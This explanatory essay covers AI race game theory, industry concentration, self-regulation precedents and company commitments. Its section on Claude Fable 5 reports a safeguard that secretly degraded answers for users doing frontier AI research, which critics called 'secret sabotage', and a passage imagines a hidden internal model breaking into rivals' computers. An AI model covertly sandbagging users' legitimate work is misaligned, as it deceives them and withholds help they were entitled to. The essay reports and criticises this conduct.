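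Both results have exceptions. If μ is 10 and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the winner among five is unlikely to be weak. When enmity and μ are both low, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is still the safest.

The model's main limitation is that each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond when a rival cuts corners or reward it for being careful.

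### Two firms that can respond to each other

Real companies can change course from month to month. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models this with two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest they can go). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which covers both technical research and society's preparedness, improves at a fixed rate g that is slower than full speed.

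There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached, called the safety line. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the probability of a disaster per unit of time. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means staying on the safety line by developing at speed g.

Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that advances its capability by 0.1 raises its own profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both advance by 0.1, both earn about 10% more. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

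The hazard may rise as the leading firm moves further above the safety line. Fudenberg and Koh reduce any such pattern to an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the safety line worth the same to the firms. Their Theorem 1 then distinguishes three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
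- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster both firms' profits grow when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, both are better off racing. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which is how much a firm slightly ahead adds to its profit growth by racing against a rival who will race whatever happens. Nothing is subtracted here because the rival's speed is the same either way. If the hazard is larger than this upper cutoff, the leader does better by staying on the safety line for a while, so all-out racing is not an equilibrium.

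Now take a constant hazard λ, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Measured in multiples of a firm's starting profit rate, the two outcomes are worth:

Joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.400

Joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (2 + λ)

At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 to each firm, which is more than pacing is worth. Both firms therefore race because they prefer to, not because they are trapped, even though a race that never stops will eventually end in disaster. Neither would want a private agreement to slow down, and threatening to punish whoever broke it would not help. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the harm to outsiders.

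At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth only 0.345, so both firms would rather pace. Yet racing is still an equilibrium.

### Why slowing down alone is not enough

Suppose each firm chooses either to pace or to race and then never changes its mind. At a hazard of 0.9, the same formulas give these payoffs to the firm choosing:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
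| The firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

A firm that slows down alone gets the worst result in the table. The hazard depends on whichever firm is more capable, so slowing down while the rival races on loses the firm customers without making anyone safer.

A leading firm can reduce the danger for a time. Fudenberg and Koh describe a firm on the safety line with a lead of 0.1. If it starts pacing, its rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up, and until then both are safe. If the rival then keeps racing, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival also starts pacing, the slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

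In the table, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms end up with 0.345 when they could have had 0.400 by pacing. Pacing can last only because real firms change their decisions. If one firm starts racing and its rival immediately notices and races too, the first firm gets 0.345 instead of 0.417, and it would have done better to keep pacing.

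*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei agreed. Such statements could help when both companies racing and both companies pacing are possible equilibria. Each company then has good reason to pace if it expects the other to, so talk might be enough to move them from the worse equilibrium to the better one. But as the table shows, each company wants its rival to pace whether or not it plans to pace itself, so a company that meant to race would have reason to say the same thing.

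The firms can also wait too long to pause. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the models already in use stay above the safety line until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other and more than about 0.06 above the line do better by racing on than by pausing. If they start at the line and race, they reach that point in about 0.12 units of time.

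Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. Patience helps too if the hazard grows with distance from the safety line, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

### What happens when models are hidden

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a company may be using an unreleased AI model that is well ahead of anything the public has seen. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a firm's capabilities stay hidden for a time L, after which the firm deploys them. In their model, only deployed capabilities bring in profit or create danger.

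A firm that secretly starts racing now has a head start of L before its rival responds. Call the value of this breakaway V(L). With a constant hazard it is

V(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ from L to ∞ of exp(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

The first part covers the time when the rival is still pacing. The second covers the race that follows, in which the firm that broke away keeps its lead. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.9, the whole expression reduces to

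V(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × exp(−2.4L)

If a firm breaks away from pacing and can't hide its models at all, it gets 0.345, the same as from joint racing. If it can hide them forever, it gets 0.417, as if the rival never responded. Breaking away is worth the same as pacing, 0.400, when exp(−2.4L) = 0.232, where L is how long models stay hidden. That makes L about 0.61. The firm has built a lead of 0.3 by that point, and with that lead it earns about 36% more than it would in an even race. If models stay hidden for longer, each firm does better by breaking away, and pacing collapses.

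At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09. Joint racing is then worth 0.385, which is close to the value of pacing, so a small head start makes up the difference. Pacing can survive any amount of secrecy if the hazard is 1 or more, but it can't survive at all if the hazard is below 0.5.

The unit of time is arbitrary, so these limits cannot be converted into months, but they can be compared with how long a race would last on average before a disaster. That is 1.1 units at a hazard of 0.9 and 1.7 units at a hazard of 0.6. Pacing remains possible if secrecy lasts no longer than about 55% of that time at the higher hazard, but only 5% at the lower one. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is moderate, because the firms then gain little by holding back.

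Evaluators embedded in AI companies could shorten the period of secrecy. According to Fudenberg and Koh, firms that care only about profit can gain by committing to let evaluators in, because it then becomes safer for each firm to hold back. But hidden models in their theory are harmless until deployment, whereas a real internal model could break into other companies' computers, or help build a more dangerous successor, before anyone outside knew it existed.

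*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper, supports the case for openness but adds that it matters how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. In its model, two firms advance at a fixed speed, and a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gains from continuing, the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped first would lose too much ground before its rival noticed.

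Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, a little more openness can make things worse, because each firm would like to wait until it is sure the other has stopped. With faster news, firms lose less by waiting, so stopping at once is no longer an equilibrium. If news gets faster still, stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again.

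### When does knowing more about a rival help?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually become more reckless when they know more about one another, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy undermines restraint. Both can be right because they study different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how able their rivals are and then make one choice, to which their rivals can't respond, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see what their rivals have been doing and respond. Armstrong's model also gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first, so a close rival forces the leader to cut corners, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's a firm that is slightly behind still earns a good profit and can catch up.

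The disagreement therefore depends on whether a company has time to react to what it learns. If AI development continues for years and the companies can adjust along the way, openness about what each is building should help. If it ends in a sprint of a few weeks that settles who leads for good, news that a rival is close behind may cause the recklessness that the Oxford model predicts. Outsiders can't easily show that a company hasn't pulled far ahead without also showing its rivals how close the race is, because an evaluator's measurements of an internal model reveal both.

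*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a more radical kind of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability research immediately. None can then get ahead, so they have no reason to race and slow down to the speed they would have chosen jointly. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes late and leaves things out, and that foreign rivals can read it too.

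### How people behave in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online to play technology companies racing each other. Their main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

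Players also earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

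In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each from a nine-round race, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only 6.8. Players still chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time from the second round on, compared with 55.8% in the 60% group and 64.0% in the 10% group. A single Unsafe move could be enough to win if the rival stayed safe, so choosing it occasionally could be reasonable. But Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% would make a difference, and they detected none. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either.

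The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. People who respond like this could sustain the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, or they could end up racing.

That result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from an analysis the researchers chose after their predictions failed. In the analysis they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still and depends on which other factors the analysis includes. The players also risked only their own winnings, a few pounds at most. In a real race the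 worst accident would hurt the rival and everyone else, and the people choosing would be executives with boards, engineers and lawyers around them.

### What changes with more than two firms

Fudenberg and Koh's main model has two firms, but the AI industry has at least four or five serious competitors. Gan's model allows any number. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it outperforms top human scientists in every field. During this period, laboratories decide how much computing power to put into making AI more capable. With three competing laboratories, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the laboratories followed a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

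The risk is 53% with two competitors and 81% with four or five. Each laboratory hurries more as their number grows, for two reasons. It has more rivals to take the prize from, and it counts a smaller share of the danger it creates, because Gan assumes the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same regardless of the number of laboratories. If every newcomer adds its own danger instead, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one laboratory to five.

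The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted his model until its results for three laboratories matched those figures, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model's own contribution is the comparison with other numbers of laboratories.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry among more firms raises the danger, because the firms spend more of a fixed pool of resources on speed and less on safety. But in an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. In these models, competition is more dangerous than a common rule or a single developer, but they differ on whether adding competitors beyond the second increases the danger.

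Restraint is still possible with more firms if they can all see one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that the argument for stopping extends from two firms to any number, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and follow. That requires every firm to see every stop immediately. With five companies in several countries, one hidden programme could be enough to make the argument fail.

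### Disagreement about the danger

The two main models also assume that everyone agrees on the risk, though executives and researchers plainly don't. Suppose, in the worked example, that one firm believes the hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.9. The optimist thinks racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.400, so it races. The pessimist would prefer to pace, but its best response to a rival that always races is to race too. One optimist is therefore enough to start the race, even if the pessimist is right. Polborn similarly finds that the most reckless competitor alone determines how much risky activity can be an equilibrium.

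A company may also want to win because it believes its own model is safer than its rivals'. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a version of this problem the "Saviour's Trap". The belief could be correct, since companies that spend different amounts on safety research may build models that are not equally dangerous. But if two companies each believe it about themselves, persuading them that AI is dangerous could make both hurry.

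### Safety work that the firms pay for

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at a fixed rate and uses none of the firms' resources. Real companies do much of the safety research themselves, using staff and computers that could otherwise build stronger models, so each is tempted to leave the work to its rivals. A company that does the research could still benefit overall, because faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

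Gan is less optimistic about what spending on safety research would achieve. In his model, making that research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept to the same speed. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Forcing every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk to about 54%, still far above the 6% under a common rule. Each laboratory in the model chooses one speed and sticks to it, so it can't reward a careful rival by slowing down or punish a reckless one by speeding up. Companies that could do both might be more cautious with the same research, but only if they could see what their rivals were doing.

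## Does it help or hurt that so few companies lead?

About five American companies build models at the frontier, and several Chinese ones follow a few months behind. That is few enough for the chief executives to negotiate directly with one another, which could make it easier to agree on restraint. It also gives a handful of private companies great influence over a technology that everyone else will have to live with.

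### How concentrated is the industry?

High costs keep the group of leading companies small. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Developers also have to pay for experiments, failed attempts and the computers that serve their customers. According to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

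Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. The shares and squares below follow from those estimates.

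| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | about 2,200 |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. The five used less than half of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation. If small users shared all the rest, the index for the whole world would be about 325. The index could rise. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's supply, and if they kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about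 80% within five years.

Revenue is more concentrated than computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts annualized revenue in the summer of 2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and over $40 billion for OpenAI. It cites estimates of $175 billion to $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. On those figures, the two companies contribute between 1,450 and 1,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, before counting Google or Microsoft.

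The index is much higher if the market is defined more narrowly. The Decoder describes a group of 34 AI startups with close to $80 billion in annual revenue, of which Anthropic and OpenAI took 89%. Anthropic had about half of the total, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. Those shares give an index of about 4,000, the same as a market split equally among two and a half companies. But a list of startups leaves out Google and Meta, so it understates the competition the two leaders face. Anthropic's share is also somewhat inflated, because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its cut.

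The Herfindahl index was meant for judging whether companies can raise prices. Safety depends more on how many companies can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, and how soon others can do the same. By that measure, the leaders' advantage is short. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's general index of capability. In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These comparisons cover released models, so the leaders' internal models are probably further ahead.

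Chinese companies are much closer to OpenAI and Anthropic in capability than in sales. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what those two earn together. But on OpenRouter, a website that gives programmers access to many models, Chinese models' share rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the asset manager Evli. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch, so they don't represent the whole market, but their choices show that customers who want a cheaper model can find one.

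The frontier developers depend on another small group of companies for computing power. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use, sometimes from rivals. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another. These suppliers could in principle cut off a developer that broke its safety promises, but they earn more when the developer grows.

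### What can so small a group decide?

A leading company can decide who gets a dangerous ability and when. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding flaws in software. In June 2026 it released one such model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, had filters for hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer restrictions, and it went to a few vetted partners. If fifty companies had been able to build an equivalent, Anthropic's caution would have achieved little. But no public body chose the partners or decided what the filters should block.

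The companies also know more about the risks than any regulator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reported that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision, although outsiders such as METR and the UK institute contributed. To challenge the result, an official would need a version of the model with its safeguards removed and a panel of specialists to use it. The American government has some of that expertise at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that the National Cyber Director asked the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

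The companies' knowledge gives them a strong position when legislators write rules. In the same week in June, Anthropic published a proposal to let the government block dangerous models, and OpenAI called for an international body that could slow development. According to Transformer, congressional staff drafting AI legislation had also taken an industry-funded trip to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state laws.

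The leading companies also influence which risks get discussed. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction was drawing attention away from harms that already exist, such as the military use of AI (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

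### Do small groups police themselves?

People who think concentration helps have three main arguments. A few companies are easier to watch than dozens, and can reach an agreement more easily. Companies that face little competition earn profits that can pay for safety work, and they have more to lose from a disaster. And when the public can't tell one company from another, each has a reason to keep the others careful.

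Evidence from banking offers some support for the argument about profits. Michael Keeley found in "Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking" (1990) that large American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default. Owners of a valuable business were apparently less willing to gamble with it. But Anthropic and OpenAI, though they dominate their market, don't yet have the financial cushion that Keeley's banks had. According to The Decoder, together they spend over $30 billion a year more than they earn, mostly on training.

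American nuclear power is the best-known case of companies policing one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities realised that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. By the end of that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees describes its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Teams that include engineers from other utilities inspect and grade each plant. INPO reveals the grades to the chief executives at a private gathering, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers. The industry's insurer also requires INPO membership.

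INPO could be forceful. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the utility's board that its management had failed, and within months the president had resigned and the chairman had retired early. Across the industry, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees's study can't show how much of that decline INPO caused, because every operator belonged to INPO, which left no non-members to compare, and the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years.

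AI companies share some of the nuclear utilities' fear of one another's accidents, but they lack two other conditions that helped INPO, the utilities' safety organization. The utilities had local monopolies and could usually pass their costs on to customers, so they lost no business by sharing safety methods, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. INPO was also backed by a federal regulator that could close a plant, and AI companies face no such regulator. INPO had more than fifty member utilities, so a small membership can't explain its success. The shared danger and the credible threat of closure seem to have mattered more.

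The chemical industry tried something similar without the threat. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association made its members adopt safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care. During its first decade, the programme had no outside audits or explicit penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), using federal data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Members' facilities improved more slowly than those of companies outside the programme.

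Dirtier companies may have joined to improve their reputations, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that in "Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

Responsible Care closely resembles the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House and in Seoul. The main difference is that a journalist can follow five famous companies more easily than the plants of more than a hundred chemical firms, so a careless AI company is less likely to go unnoticed. But King and Lenox could measure pollution because the law made every sizeable plant report it, and nobody has an equivalent figure for how dangerous an AI company's conduct is.

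### Does more competition lower standards?

Two studies of businesses that certify things for paying customers suggest that more competition can make their judgments less reliable. One is Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's "How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?" (2011). Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated corporate bond ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded from about one in ten ratings in the late 1990s to about one in three a decade later. Becker and Milbourn compared industries where Fitch gained a lot of business with those where it gained little. Where Fitch grew more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

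Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang dispute this finding in "Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?" (2015). They found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they accounted for lasting differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose companies deserved better ratings.

The evidence from car inspections is stronger. In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions tests that cars must pass. "Customer-Driven Misconduct" (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Because the state restricted prices, the garages competed partly by being lenient.

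In both businesses, the customer wants a favourable result and other people bear the harm. Evaluators that AI companies choose and pay fit this pattern better than the companies themselves do. The companies fit it only when customers dislike a safeguard. A biologist whose harmless question gets blocked may switch to a model with looser filters, just as a driver may switch to a more lenient garage. More competition should therefore weaken the safeguards that customers dislike and strengthen the ones they want.

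### Who should control the strongest models?

Critics of concentration worry more about power than about lax standards. Olson quotes the investor Gavin Baker: "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." In August Baker also said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The remark is second-hand, and Baker's case is just as strong without it. Good intentions don't make a private company answerable to the people it affects, and its next chief executive may not share those intentions.

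Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that publishing model weights would keep power from collecting in a few companies, and that society would be safer if large institutions had AI good enough to check smaller bad actors. He acknowledged that openness also suited Meta commercially, because Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models and doesn't want to depend on a rival's. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, so even the best-known corporate advocate of openness has kept the right to decide when a model is too dangerous to share.

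David Sacks thinks an agency that approved models would delay American companies while Chinese ones carried on. He compares it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks says Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei rejects that choice. He told his critics that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running strong models takes so much computing power, but that this is very different from a future with only one or a few companies. He argued that open-weight models solve only part of the problem, since their users still need computers to run them. He wants rules that allow open weights and address their particular risks. In his view, whether a rule helps the leading companies depends on what it contains.

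Amodei is probably right about the cause of the concentration. The industry became this concentrated while the federal government imposed hardly any safety rules, so removing the remaining rules would not produce many more frontier developers. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, but restaurants are cheap to open, so his other example, cars, is better. Carmaking is concentrated mainly because factories are expensive, and few people conclude that cars should go uninspected. But Amodei's answer doesn't fully address Baker's concern. If computing power concentrates control whatever the rules are, somebody still has to hold the few companies to account.

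### Would safety rules protect the leaders?

George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). A large company can gain from a strict rule if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a startup with $100 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance.

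Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, accuses Amodei of wanting this in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He objects to three proposals. Compulsory independent tests would be too expensive for small firms and would push open models off the market. Complicated compliance rules would favour companies with large legal departments. Export controls on chips would hold back Chinese rivals, although he thinks they have spurred China to build its own chip industry.

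Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones, usually by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training budget. Such exemptions can work. California's Senate Bill 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. You and Bye report that every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic was recently earning less than $1 billion a year, so the $500 million threshold spares many of the companies trying to catch up and addresses Miller's complaint about the ten-person startup.

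The complaint about open models is harder to answer. If the government can block any model above a certain level of ability, an exemption based on revenue won't help a small company that publishes a very capable one. The company also can't promise to monitor users or withdraw the model later, because other people will already have copies. A rule can be justified on safety grounds and still remove Anthropic's cheapest competitors. A legislator would have to ask whether the danger is real and whether a less restrictive rule would deal with it, and Anthropic's motives don't answer either question.

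Concentration makes a broken promise easier to see, but dependence on a few suppliers can reduce what a company loses by breaking one. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5. The British government has since begun studying what losing American models would cost its economy, Kahn reports, and it is putting £500 million into a sovereign AI fund. A government that can't manage without a company's model will hesitate to punish that company, and customers without a good alternative can't punish it either.

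### What do open-weight models do to a promise of restraint?

Open-weight models give customers and governments the alternative they need, but they also limit what a promise to hold back can achieve. Suppose a frontier developer finds that a new model is dangerously good at hacking and keeps it private. If the recent pattern holds, anyone could download a model of similar ability about six months later. Users can remove that model's safeguards, and its maker can't recall it.

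Six months could give software companies time to find and repair the flaws that the new model can exploit, which is why Anthropic gave early access to partners who defend important software. It would help less against a biological threat if a defence, such as a new vaccine, took years to develop. The value of holding back depends on how much protection other people can build before the open models arrive.

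The delay also depends on why the followers are so close. If they make their own discoveries at their own speed, a pause at the frontier lets them catch up. But some may be learning from the leaders' models by training on their answers, which is called distillation. Fable 5 has filters to detect attempts at it. To the extent that followers rely on distillation, a company that keeps its best model private slows them down too, so the delay is longer than the usual gap suggests. We can't tell from the published gaps which explanation matters more, because nobody has yet seen the leaders stop for long.

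Open models also put commercial pressure on companies that show restraint. Olson reports that some American businesses already use Chinese models to save money and to avoid depending on companies that might become competitors. Washington could restrict those models as part of a slowdown, but these businesses would probably object, and reasonably so, because the restriction would leave them dependent on the few American companies that had asked for it.

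### The safeguard that Anthropic hid from its users

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a restriction aimed at people building rival models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. The restriction covered requests about frontier model development, such as building the systems that train a large model or designing specialised chips. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling users, by altering the request, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a slightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

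Anthropic already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In the system card, it said it enforced the ban this way because it feared speeding up developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's own researchers could still use the model to build its successors.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). He thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about scientists who needed help with the AI side of their work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

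Anthropic gave way within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. It called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Under the revised system card of June 11, the Claude app hands such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Programmers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason.

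The change ended the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Anthropic had at least disclosed the policy in a public system card, which is how its critics found out. But the hidden version was a bad idea even by Anthropic's own standards. The same system card lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a badly behaved model could cause harm, and Anthropic had deliberately given Fable a limited form of that behaviour.

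Ball's broader accusation is harder to judge, because a company might restrict its best research tool either out of sincere fear of a reckless rival or only to stay ahead. Transformer argues that people should worry less about Anthropic's motive and more about who gets to make the decision. But taking a rival buyer's case to a regulator would be slow, and forcing a company to sell its strongest model to competitors could spread the danger the restriction was meant to contain.

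Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction, so that the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could (Fortune, 2026). Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition", but the second-placed company could use the model to overtake the leader, and the new leader's model could then help the next company do the same. Still, his rule would make the leader give up something valuable, so accepting it would be much better evidence of a company's sincerity than Anthropic's restriction on its rivals was.

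## How many of their promises have the companies kept?

Nobody has a full count, because many of the promises concern things that outsiders can't see. Wang and colleagues came closest, scoring sixteen companies on the eight commitments they had made to the White House. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had joined the other fifteen only in July 2024 and had had just five months to act.

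### Scoring the White House commitments

The commitments are too loosely worded to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. Two researchers separately judged every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

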